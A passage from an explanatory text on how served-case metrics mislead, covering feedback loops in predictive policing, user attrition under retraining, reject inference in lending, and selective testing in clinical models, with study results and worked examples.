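Some systems decide where to look for cases instead of which cases to accept. Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur to help police choose where to patrol. Officers log the crimes they find, and the software uses those records for its next forecast. An area without patrols produces fewer records, so it looks safer, much as the untested patients in Chang and Wiens's example look healthy.

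*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this with a model in which one officer covers two areas. An urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to the incidents on record. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

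If the two areas have the same crime rate, each should get half the patrols. But each area's long-run share is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so retraining does not make the system converge to an equal split.

If the rates differ even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. Suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, so area B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If the urn starts out evenly split, area B gets the right share of the new balls, 52.4%. But once area B has 52.4% of all the balls, it gets more visits as well as a higher rate per visit, so its share of the new balls rises to 54.8%. The share keeps climbing, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run the officer goes only to area B.

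This happens because the urn counts incidents but not visits. A visit that finds nothing adds no ball, so an area with more crime can look the same in the records as one with more patrols. The lending loop at least corrects a wrong acceptance, because a default counts against similar applicants, but in the urn no visit to an area ever reduces its count.

### The Oakland simulation

Ensign and colleagues built on *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which tested an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of policing software. The algorithm is adapted from earthquake models. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for its location, and the effect then fades, as the risk of aftershocks does.

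To find out what police records miss, Lum and Isaac needed a separate estimate of crime. They studied drug offences in Oakland, California, because a national health survey asks people about drug use. They estimated the number of drug users in each part of the city by combining the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents with the same demographic make-up as the city. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere.

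They then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm's choices didn't affect the records, so this disparity didn't come from feedback. It came from using records of police activity as a measure of crime.

To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac increased recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers and added the extra crimes to the data used for later forecasts. The forecasts for the targeted places rose further and further above those for other places. The 20% increase is an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols uncovered more crime but doesn't test whether they do.

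Ensign and colleagues used the same data to set up their urn model. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, the next had 379, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimates of daily drug use in the three areas were much closer together, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents. So the top area had 87 times as many records as the random one but only about 1.6 times the estimated drug use.

They ran each comparison 1,000 times. They also looked at a mixture that gave half the weight to incidents residents reported, which don't depend on where officers patrol. The last column below comes from putting the Oakland rates into the paper's equation for that mixture.

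| Areas | Right share for the top area | Long-run share, incidents found by officers only | Long-run share, half the weight on residents' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top area and second area | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Top area and random area | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Residents' reports thus remove most of the error in this model, partly because it assumes that residents report crime at the true rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that, in practice, reporting varies by area and type of crime.

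### Objections to the policing studies

The Markup (2021), a news organisation, pointed out that the Oakland study didn't use actual PredPol predictions. Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm themselves on records they had chosen. Critics added that PredPol uses crime reports instead of arrests and doesn't forecast drug crime, and that people don't always take drugs where they live.

Lum answered the critics in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data did include crime reports that led to no arrest. She and Isaac chose drug crime because it was the offence for which they had an independent estimate. About 65% of the incidents were for possession, and research suggests that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. She also argued, correctly, that the feedback result doesn't depend on the estimates of drug use,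 but it does depend on the assumed 20%.

The objection about the type of data is harder to dismiss. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler argue that most predictive policing software relies on victims' reports of crimes such as burglary and car theft. If so, the software behaves more like the last column of the table than the one before it. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the paper that introduced PredPol's algorithm.

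A randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police compared target areas chosen by an algorithm with those chosen by a human analyst. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas, drawn at random by one or the other. The proportion of arrests by racial group did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Within the target areas, arrests were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but so was recorded crime, and the number of arrests per crime was no higher.

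The trial is reassuring about one use of the algorithm over a few months, but it provides little evidence about feedback. Days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's map shared the same history of records, so a slow drift in those records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison also can't show whether arrests were already biased under the analysts. They add that there may be reason for pessimism if software relies on records of arrests or of offences where officers have more discretion.

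The urn model also leaves out deterrence. If patrols prevent crime, an area may produce fewer records after officers arrive, which would weaken the loop. In the Los Angeles trial, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps at the average level of patrol and by 3.5% with the analysts' maps, but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm's maps worked better.

### Correcting for where officers went

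Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the records before they reach the software. When officers discover a crime in one area, the force keeps the record with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If area A gets 90% of the patrols, the force keeps 10% of these records from area A and 90% of those from area B.

Suppose area A gets a share *s* of patrols and area B gets the rest, and a visit finds a crime with probability λ_A in area A and λ_B in area B. The chance that a day adds a record is *s* × λ_A × (1 − *s*) for area A and (1 − *s*) × λ_B × *s* for area B. Both contain the factor *s*(1 − *s*), so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever the current split of patrols. The force counts residents' reports in full for both areas because patrols didn't produce them.

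In the Oakland simulations, the filtered urns settled near the correct shares of 56.7% and 61.0%. Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter on PredPol's algorithm, with 300 simulated years for each comparison. Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely from run to run and didn't settle on the correct shares. With it, they were still noisy but fluctuated around those shares.

The filter works only if the force records where officers went and keeps sending them to both areas. If officers stop patrolling one area, they discover no crimes there for the force to keep in its data. The filter also depends on a visit being equally likely to uncover a given crime in either area. If officers log offences in one area that they would ignore in the other, the filtered records will still contain that difference, and Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might not work in that case.

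## What happens when badly served users leave?

In the loops described so far, an institution decides which cases produce data, as when a lender refuses an applicant or a police force sends its officers elsewhere. Users can make that decision too, since someone who keeps getting wrong answers may stop asking. Their requests then disappear from both the accuracy figure and the next training set. These cases drop out at arrival, the first selection step.

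### A model that never changes

A second hypothetical service answers every request it receives. It starts with 1,000 users, who each send one request a month. The model is right 90% of the time for the 500 users in group A and 60% of the time for the 500 in group B. The operator never changes the model, nobody new joins, and the share of each group that stays for another month equals the model's accuracy for that group.

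| Month | Users in group A | Users in group B | Right answers | Accuracy over current users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 750 | 75% |
| 2 | 450 | 300 | 585 | 78% |
| 3 | 405 | 180 | about 473 | about 81% |
| 12 | about 157 | about 2 | about 142 | about 90% |

Accuracy over current users rises every month, although the model stays the same and the service helps fewer people. Coverage stays at 100% because the service answers every request in its logs. The operator would see the decline only by keeping all 1,000 original users in the denominator.

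As with declined requests, the harm depends on what fallback users have. By month 3, 415 users have left, and the model would have answered about 67% of their requests correctly. If they have no fallback, the population outcome rate has fallen from 75% to 47%.

When retention equals accuracy, average accuracy rises each month by the variance of accuracy across users divided by the current average, so it rises faster when accuracy varies more between users. In month 1, every user's accuracy is 15 points away from the average of 75%, so the variance is 0.15², or 0.0225. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.03, which is the 3-point rise.

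This effect can hide a worse model. Suppose the operator releases an update in month 2 that lowers accuracy by 2 points for both groups. The model now gets 88% of 450 requests right in one group and 58% of 300 in the other, or 570 out of 750 (76%). The dashboard shows a 1-point improvement on month 1, even though accuracy fell for both groups.

### When accuracy over current users can't fall

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*. They use a method from evolutionary biology, treating the model's accuracy for a group as that group's fitness. Proposition 4.1 in the March 2025 version covers a classifier that the operator trains once and never updates. In the long run, the only groups left are those for which the classifier was initially most accurate, and accuracy over the remaining users is at least as high as it was at the start.

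Accuracy doesn't fall along the way either. With a fixed classifier, the rate at which average accuracy changes is the sum of each group's change in share multiplied by its accuracy. Saig and Rosenfeld assume that this sum is positive whenever the mix is changing. Their full set of assumptions is:

- Each user belongs to exactly one group, and every group is present at the start.
- The data within each group keeps the same distribution, so a fixed classifier's accuracy for the group stays constant.
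- Changes in the groups' shares are positively correlated with their accuracy.
- Groups affect each other only through the classifier, and no outside force, such as a campaign to win users back, changes the mix.

The result is about shares of users, so it holds whether the service is growing or shrinking. It describes the final mix of users but not how quickly the service reaches it.

The third assumption is the easiest to doubt, since whether people stay also depends on their alternatives. Suppose group A has good alternatives and only 70% of its users stay, while group B has none and 95% stay. The next month has 350 users from group A and 475 from group B, and accuracy falls from 75% to 72.7%, so departures don't always raise the average.

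### Retraining on the users who remain

Most operators do retrain. Saig and Rosenfeld first analyse an ideal case where the operator always deploys the most accurate classifier of a given type for the current mix of users. Accuracy over current users still rises, and in every stable outcome only one group remains, unless several groups share the same best classifier and get the same accuracy from it.

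To see why, imagine a graph with group A's share of users on the horizontal axis and overall accuracy on the vertical. Each fixed classifier is a straight line from its accuracy for group B on the left to its accuracy for group A on the right. An operator that always picks the best classifier follows the highest line at each point. The upper edge of a set of straight lines bends upwards, so its highest points are at the ends, where only one group is left. Since groups that are served more accurately grow, the mix moves uphill towards one of those ends.

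In the paper's example with two groups, a mix of 70% A and 30% B gives an accuracy of about 97% for A and 78% for B, so group A keeps growing. An even split is an equilibrium, but any small imbalance grows. If the classifier is frozen, its first version determines which group survives, but with retraining the survivor can depend on the initial mix and the type of model the operator chooses.

Saig and Rosenfeld show that all groups present at an equilibrium have equal expected accuracy, which is one common definition of fairness. A fairness auditor who looks only at current users could therefore find no disparity because the badly served group has already left.

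Groups can coexist stably when training falls short of the ideal, as it does in practice. One of the paper's constructions uses a standard algorithm that is biased against the less common answer in each group. Because the common answer in one group is the rare one in the other, the biases cancel out when the operator trains on both. If one group grows at the other's expense, it loses more from the imbalance than it gains from its own size, so the mix returns to balance.

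Saig and Rosenfeld found similar behaviour with real images and simulated users. They divided handwritten digits into one group with mostly even digits and another with mostly odd ones, then mislabelled a fifth of the examples of each group's common digits. A neural network trained on this data had a stable equilibrium with both groups present, at 80.4% accuracy. In another test, one group had ordinary photographs and the other had mirror images of them. Accuracy was 93.5% with both groups and 92.6% with either alone, but the outcome with both groups was unstable.

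An operator can stabilise such a mix by underweighting the group that has grown when training the model. If the balanced mix is 50–50 and group A has grown to 60%, the operator weights the data as if group A made up 40%. To do this, the operator needs to know which group each user belongs to and what the balanced mix is.

### Adding newcomers

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, had earlier studied a model in which new users keep arriving. The expected number of users in group *k* in the next round is

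λ_k(*t* + 1) = λ_k(*t*) × ν(*R*_k(*t*)) + *b*_k

where λ_k(*t*) is the current number, *R*_k(*t*) is the group's average loss under the current model, and *b*_k is the number of newcomers per round. The retention function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. In each round, the operator trains a new model to minimise the average loss over current users.

Newcomers keep a group from vanishing, but the mix can still become very uneven. Suppose 100 people join each group of the two-group service every month, and the model stays fixed. Group A levels off at 100/0.1 = 1,000 users and group B at 100/0.4 = 250. Average accuracy is then 84% for current users but only 75% for newcomers.

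Retraining can create such a gap between groups that start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that each started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 more in each round. The share of a group's users who stayed was equal to the model's accuracy for that group. One classification rule worked well for both groups, but the best rule for one group alone was right only half the time for the other. The first model was close to the rule that worked for both. Random variation then left slightly fewer users in one group, so the next model fit the other group slightly better, and the difference grew. In most runs, the smaller group lost accuracy rapidly after about 300 rounds, and after 500 rounds it supplied almost none of the data.

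### When an equal split is unstable

Hashimoto and colleagues derive a condition under which two equally large and equally well-served groups will become unequal. When the mix of users shifts slightly, retraining changes each group's loss. The equal split is unstable if this effect is stronger than the user base's ability to absorb the shift. High turnover with a steady flow of newcomers helps restore the balance, while users who react strongly to losses make it harder to keep.

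The paper's simplest example is a model that gives every user the same number. The right number is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and a user's loss is the squared distance from the right number. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so with equal groups the model gives 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. The retention function is *e*^(−loss), so about 37% of users stay each round. Here the first quantity is 4 and the second is 2(*e* − 1), or about 3.4, so the equal split is unstable.

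Suppose the second group makes up 51% of users. The mean moves to 0.02, which lowers that group's loss to 0.960 and raises the other's to 1.040. Retention is 38.3% for the larger group and 35.3% for the smaller one. In one round, the larger group's share rises to 51.1%, even though equal numbers of newcomers join each group. The imbalance grows by about 10% a round at first, and the model eventually gives everyone the answer that is right for one group.

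### The autocomplete experiment

To measure retention among people, Hashimoto and colleagues tested software that suggests the next word as someone types. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets that earlier research had estimated to be in either African-American English or Standard American English. They used five mixes, with African-American English making up 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90%. For each mix, they trained one model in the usual way and another with a method meant to protect small groups, for a total of ten models.

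They then recruited 1,000 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant used one system to retype ten tweets in one of the two dialects, with 50 people for every combination of system and dialect. Afterwards, participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions in their own writing. They treated the share who said yes as the retention rate and put it into their equation to simulate what would happen over time.

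In these simulations, the protective method raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both fell slightly for the other group. The experiment shows that the training method can affect whether people say they would use a product again. But no participant actually left a service, and the researchers assigned participants a dialect regardless of how they normally wrote. A live test of the whole loop would have been "prohibitively expensive", according to the paper.

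### Training for the worst case

The protective method, distributionally robust optimization, doesn't need group labels, unlike the worst-group training that Jones and colleagues used. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the current users. The robust method minimises the average loss under the worst reweighting of those users within a set distance of the actual mix.

If every group makes up at least a share α of the users, a distance of (1/α − 1)² is enough to include a population made up entirely of any one group. For a minimum share of 20%, that distance is 16. The worst-case loss is then at least as high as any group's loss, so reducing it lowers the upper bound on every group's loss. In practice, the training procedure ignores examples whose loss is below a cut-off and minimises the average squared excess of the others over that cut-off.

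In the two-group simulation, the robust method remained stable and kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when the smaller group made up 1% of users, its accuracy was about 75%.

The method requires the operator to guess the minimum group share, and a low guess can make the ceiling too loose to be useful. Training may then concentrate on a few unlucky users in a group that is doing well on average. The method also gives more weight to any high-loss example, including mislabelled data and examples that an attacker has planted. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, where the groups it implicitly protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

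The guarantee over time also depends on the retention function and the number of newcomers, which the operator may not know. If a group has almost disappeared from the data, no training method can reliably control its loss.

### Equalising the thing that makes people leave

Another approach is to require equal treatment of the groups in every round. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, show that this can fail if the operator equalises the wrong quantity. They use the same kind of retention equation to study a system that accepts everyone who scores above a threshold. They test three common requirements: the same threshold for both groups, equal acceptance rates, and equal false positive rates.

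Zhang and colleagues prove that when users leave because of errors, a group with lower retention than the other in the first round keeps shrinking as a share of users, towards a limit. This holds under all three requirements, given conditions that include a nearly empty system at the start. As the other group grows, it has more influence on the threshold, which moves further from what the smaller group needs. In simulations with artificial data, one group came to dominate even in some cases where the other had more newcomers.

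If the operator equalises the error rate instead, both groups have the same retention, and each group's share of users settles at its share of newcomers. This preserves the mix but doesn't guarantee good service. A model that is right 60% of the time for both groups would meet the requirement and still lose 40% of its users every round.

The right requirement depends on why people leave. A speech recognition user may leave because of errors, while a loan applicant may leave because of a refusal, even a correct one. Zhang and colleagues show how to choose a requirement once the operator has a model of departures, but they leave estimating such a model from real data to future work. They also tested their theory on a standard dataset of people's incomes, which doesn't record departures, so they had to assume the retention rule there too.

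### Do real users leave because of errors?

There is much less evidence for this link than theory that relies on it. Saig and Rosenfeld assume it, as do Zhang and colleagues, and the autocomplete experiment measured only what people said they would do.

In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Amazon Music, used logs of about 410 million interactions between users and items on a large commercial music platform. They report a high correlation between the rate at which users left and how well the service matched their preferences. Listeners with niche tastes left disproportionately often.

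The researchers also fitted a mathematical model to user profiles derived from the logs. In this model, users return more often if the system identifies their taste correctly more than half the time, and less often otherwise. When the profiles of mainstream and niche users overlap, the system moves towards losing the niche group if the mainstream share is above a threshold. More overlap lowers the threshold. The departures on the platform were consistent with the model's conditions.

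Actual departures are better evidence than survey answers, but they don't show that poor recommendations were the cause. Niche listeners might leave because the catalogue lacks the music they want, which would also make good recommendations harder. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are losing interest in a service listen less and give it less information about their tastes.

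To separate these explanations, an operator could randomly give some users a more accurate version of the system and others a less accurate one, then count how many in each group were still active months later. Without such an experiment, the operator can compare return rates after right and wrong answers to similar requests. This comparison is weaker because users who ask harder questions may differ in other ways that affect whether they return.

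## How wrong have served-case metrics been where someone could check?

Measuring the error in a served-case metric requires outcomes for cases that would normally go unseen. A few researchers have had these outcomes, for instance because a lender approved some loans at random. Others simulated a whole population, or took complete records and hid part of them. A simulation can show exactly how an error arises, but the size of the error depends on the settings the researchers chose, so real outcomes are better evidence of how large it is in practice.

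### Loans that a lender approved at random

Monedo, a financial technology company, made small consumer loans in Spain. Kozodoi and colleagues studied its records from 2013 to 2019, which include 39,579 applications that it accepted after scoring and 18,047 that it rejected. Monedo also approved 1,967 applications at random, without scoring them, so that sample includes people whom the scorecard would normally have rejected.

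A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row. The bad rate was 39% among the accepted applicants and 66% in the random sample. Chance variation in a sample that size is about two percentage points either way, so it can't explain the gap.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the bad rate among the applicants Monedo rejected. Kozodoi and colleagues put its historical acceptance rate at 20–40%. With an overall bad rate of 66%, between about 73% and 84% of rejected applicants would have been bad risks. The raw counts can't be used for this estimate because they imply an acceptance rate of 69%, and the bad rate among rejected applicants would then have to exceed 100%. Either the data set leaves out many rejected applications, or the random sample came from a different mix of applicants.

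The gap in bad rates shows that the two groups differ, but it doesn't measure how badly a lender would misjudge its scorecard by testing it on accepted applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues measured that error by training a scorecard on some of the accepted applicants, estimating its performance in several ways, and comparing each estimate with its actual performance on the random sample.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

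One of these methods was their own, which they call Bayesian evaluation. It works as follows:

1. Combine accepted applicants, whose outcomes the lender knows, with rejected applicants from the same period.
2. Give each rejected applicant an estimated probability of default. This can be the score from the original decision or a new one from a scorecard the lender already uses.
3. Draw an outcome for each rejected applicant at random, using that probability. Someone with an estimate of 70% defaults in about 70% of draws.
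4. Compute the metric on everyone, treating the drawn outcomes as real.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and average the results until another draw barely changes the average.

Suppose the operator of the help service estimates that version 1 would have got 50 of its 100 declined requests right. Version 1's estimated accuracy on the population is then (720 + 50) / 1,000, or 77%. If the estimate for the declined requests is 10 percentage points too high, the population estimate is 1 point too high. For version 2, which declined 400 requests, the same error would make the population estimate 4 points too high.

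A simple average like this doesn't need random draws, because adding up the probabilities gives the same answer. But metrics that compare cases with one another, such as the AUC, need a full set of outcomes. The AUC is the chance that a scorecard gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen bad loan than to a randomly chosen good one. A perfect scorecard has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The table shows each method's typical error on the Monedo data, as the root mean square difference between the estimate and the actual value. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The last column gives the error for the bad rate among the applicants the scorecard ranks safest, averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%.

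| Method | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in bad rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on accepted applicants only | 0.1234 | 0.0306 | 0.0356 |
| Reweight the accepted applicants | 0.1277 | 0.0348 | 0.0315 |
| Doubly robust estimate | not available | 0.0506 | 0.1167 |
| Bayesian evaluation | 0.0111 | 0.0073 | 0.0130 |

A scorecard trained on accepted applicants had an actual AUC of about 0.80 on the random sample, which is 0.30 better than guessing. An error of 0.12 is large compared with that margin, but because it is a root mean square error, it doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

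Reweighting the accepted applicants hardly helped. The doubly robust method, which combines such weights with a prediction of the scorecard's errors on rejected applicants, did worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had to adapt this method to lending, which may partly explain its poor result.

Bayesian evaluation usually takes the probabilities in step 2 from a model trained on accepted applicants, even though the lender uses the method because it doubts such models. If the probabilities come from the scorecard under test, the drawn outcomes will agree with its scores, so they can't reveal that it ranks rejected applicants wrongly. The probabilities were evidently good enough at Monedo, but confirming this required the random sample. Monedo also approved loans automatically, which makes it more plausible that the recorded features explain its decisions. The method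 might do worse at a lender whose staff often overrule the scorecard.

Better estimates could be worth a lot to a lender. Kozodoi and colleagues used each method to choose the most profitable acceptance rate between 10% and 50%. Using Bayesian evaluation earned up to 5.67 cents more per dollar lent than using accepted applicants alone, whereas their best correction to the training data added at most 2.07 cents. They took loan sizes and interest rates from US statistics instead of Monedo's records. The advantage of Bayesian evaluation also shrank when a default cost the lender very little or nearly the whole loan, because every method then led to much the same acceptance rate.

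Most earlier studies of rejected applicants could test only on accepted ones. In *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, Barakova, Glennon and Palvia instead used a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records. They found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affects the accuracy of forecasts.

### A simulated lender that keeps retraining

Kozodoi and colleagues also simulated a lender in a market where 70% of applicants would default. In each round, 100 people apply, and the lender accepts the 15 that its scorecard ranks safest. It learns how those loans turn out, adds them to its records and retrains the scorecard. The researchers ran this 500-round simulation 100 times. In every round, they compared the lender's estimate of its scorecard's performance with the scorecard's actual performance on 3,000 applicants drawn from the whole market.

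When tested on accepted applicants, the scorecard had an average estimated bad rate of about 1.4%. On the whole market, the average was about 21%. Both averages cover acceptance rates from 20% to 40%, as in the last column of the table above.

No scorecard could have achieved 1.4% in this market. Only 30 in every 100 applicants are good, so a lender that accepts 40 must accept at least 10 bad ones, a bad rate of at least 25%. Averaged over acceptance rates from 20% to 40%, even a perfect scorecard would have a bad rate of about 7%.

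The 1.4% estimate is so low because the lender tested only on applicants it had already accepted. They are roughly the safest 15% of the market, so the safest 20–40% of them are only about 3–6% of all applicants. A lender that kept accepting 15% would presumably see a default rate below 21%. The error would hurt a lender that relied on the 1.4% estimate when deciding to accept more people.

Bayesian evaluation reduced the typical error in the bad rate from 0.20 to 0.09. Its estimates were almost right on average, and its larger errors tended to make the scorecard look worse than it was, which is the safer mistake for a lender. In further simulations with deliberately less accurate probabilities, the method still did better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

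In other simulations, the lender could overrule its scorecard using a feature the scorecard couldn't see, so outcomes were missing not at random. Bayesian evaluation became less accurate, but it remained much closer to the truth than a test on accepted applicants, which understated the bad rate by 0.21 on average across these simulations.

### When served cases make a model look worse

A lender accepts the applicants it expects to repay, so the default rate among its borrowers is lower than it would be among all applicants. Other systems remove the cases they are most certain about, so their performance is measured on harder cases. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated both situations along with three others.

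They generated 10,000 cases with two features and gave the model the exact formula for the probability of a positive outcome, so its predictions were as good as possible, though some were still wrong by chance. They then hid outcomes according to five patterns and measured the model on the cases whose outcomes were still visible. Sensitivity is the medical name for recall.

| Outcomes more likely to be seen | Sensitivity | Precision | AUC |
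|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (true values) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Hard cases, with predictions near 50% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Easy cases, with predictions near 0% or 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Negative outcomes | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Positive outcomes | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

The model's measured sensitivity is 0.63 or 0.85, depending on whose outcomes the evaluator sees. If hard cases are over-represented among them, the model appears worse than it is.

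When the chance of seeing an outcome depends only on the outcome, sensitivity stays the same, because it uses only the positive cases and the hidden ones are no different from the rest. Precision changes because it also depends on the ratio of positive to negative cases. Suppose the model flags 75 of 100 positive cases and 25 of 100 negative ones, so its precision is 75%. If half of the positive outcomes go missing, the flagged cases include about 37.5 true positives and 25 false positives, and precision falls to 60%, close to the simulated figure.

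Corbin and colleagues also checked calibration (whether, for example, 30% of cases with a predicted risk of 30% turn out positive). Calibration remained correct when hard or easy cases were over-represented, but not when the outcome itself affected which cases had a result. This was nearly the opposite of what they found for sensitivity. A good calibration plot on served cases therefore doesn't guarantee that the measured sensitivity or AUC applies to everyone.

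Weighting each visible case by the inverse of its chance of being visible recovered the true value of every metric. But the researchers had set those chances themselves, and an evaluator with real data would have to estimate them.

### An alert that removes the easiest cases

Corbin and colleagues ran a more realistic test, using Stanford hospital records and simulating only the deployment. They trained three models to predict whether a laboratory result would be abnormal, one each for hematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells), sodium and troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases). The final evaluation used 10,000 tests from 2020 for each model.

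The models were meant to reduce unnecessary testing. In the simulation, an alert advises a doctor not to order a test if the model is very sure of the result. If the doctor follows the advice, the patient avoids a blood draw, but nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Doctors still order the tests whose results the model is less sure of, so the model seems to do worse after deployment even if its predictions haven't changed.

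On the tests that remained, AUC was up to 20% below its true value. Corbin and colleagues point out that a hospital could wrongly conclude from this that the model was failing and switch off a useful system.

Their solution is to withhold some alerts at random. If the computer withholds 5% of them, doctors order those tests as usual, and the hospital gets results for a random sample of the cases the model was sure about. Each of these results counts 20 times in the evaluation, while each result from a case that wouldn't have triggered an alert counts once. This method recovered the true AUC at every alert threshold the researchers tried.

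The evaluation leaves out tests that doctors order despite an alert. These cases wouldn't be a random sample, because a doctor who ignores the advice may know something about the patient that isn't in the record. Since these tests are left out, the method doesn't depend on how often doctors obey the alerts. But withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate less precise. If 1% of alerts are withheld, each result from a withheld alert counts 100 times, so a few unusual patients can change the estimate considerably.

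The outcomes in this simulation are real, but the records include only tests that doctors had ordered, so the true AUC is for all ordered tests, not all patients. Health researchers often struggle to avoid such limits. Chauhan and colleagues cite a review of 152 prediction studies, 63 of which either used patients who didn't represent the intended population or gave too little information to tell.

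### Patients whom doctors never tested

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, followed patients who never had the definitive test. They studied models meant to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, such as a heart attack, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). Doctors confirm the diagnosis by catheterisation, passing a tube into the arteries of the heart.

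The data cover visits to the emergency department of an urban academic hospital: 2,437 by patients who had a catheterisation within ten days and 65,854 by patients who had neither a catheterisation nor a stress test. The researchers trained three ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would get a stent or bypass surgery.

Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Untested patients had no diagnosis to predict, so the researchers checked whether the models' scores predicted a major cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or death, within 30 days. For these patients the AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing. With the lowest AUC, a patient who had an event was given a higher risk score than one who didn't only 38% of the time.

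Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. Some forms of acute coronary syndrome, such as unstable angina, may not show up on an ECG. If the ECG looks normal, doctors order a catheterisation only when something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Catheterised patients with normal ECGs are therefore often ill, and a model that sees only the ECG learns that a normal one is a sign of danger, even though it is reassuring among untested patients.

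A simulation in the same study shows how strong this effect can be. In one setting, 70% of the disease is invisible on the ECG, and testing depends heavily on a warning sign that isn't available to the model. The rates below follow from the paper's equations.

| Group | Disease rate with the least suspicious ECG | Disease rate with the most suspicious ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
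| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

A model that estimates these risks perfectly for tested patients will rank untested patients the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.38. Reweighting based on the ECG alone made no difference, because the ECG doesn't show the warning sign. Reweighting based on both the ECG and the warning sign raised the AUC to 0.64, as did training the model only on the form of disease that the ECG can show.

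To test the explanation on patients, the researchers trained models for particular diagnoses on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China. Every patient in that data had undergone angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The researchers then applied the models to the emergency department patients. The table gives the AUC for each group and outcome.

| Diagnosis the model learned | Catheterised: stent or bypass | Catheterised: cardiovascular event | Untested: cardiovascular event |
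|---|---|---|---|
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack without the classic ECG sign (NSTEMI) | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

A hospital choosing by the first column would pick the model for any acute coronary syndrome, which was almost useless among untested patients. The model for blocked arteries performed best in those patients. When the researchers divided them into ten equal groups by that model's score, 2.7% of the lowest-scoring group and 30.5% of the highest-scoring group had an event. When they used the unstable angina model's score instead, the event rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest group to 5.7% in the highest.

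However, much of the contrast between the first and last columns comes from the change of outcome. When the outcome was cardiovascular events, the blocked-artery model was the best of these four even among catheterised patients, and the unstable angina model was worse than guessing. The blocked-artery model did better among untested patients than among catheterised ones, so the served-case metric understated its performance on untested patients. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because catheterised patients often receive treatment that affects whether they have an event.

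The results for unstable angina fit the proposed explanation well. Those for NSTEMI are less clear, since this kind of heart attack can also occur with a normal ECG, yet the model for it held up among untested patients. Other causes may contribute. For example, doctors may avoid an invasive procedure in very frail patients, who are more likely to die for other reasons. The study is strong evidence that good results on tested patients may not carry over to untested ones, but the size of the error in the diagnosis itself can't be measured, because the true diagnoses of untested patients are unknown.

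### When some groups get fewer tests

The error can also differ between groups of patients. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) uses the term "disparate censorship" for differences in testing rates across patient groups. These differences are especially harmful when untested patients are recorded as healthy, as in the hospital data that Chang and Wiens later studied.

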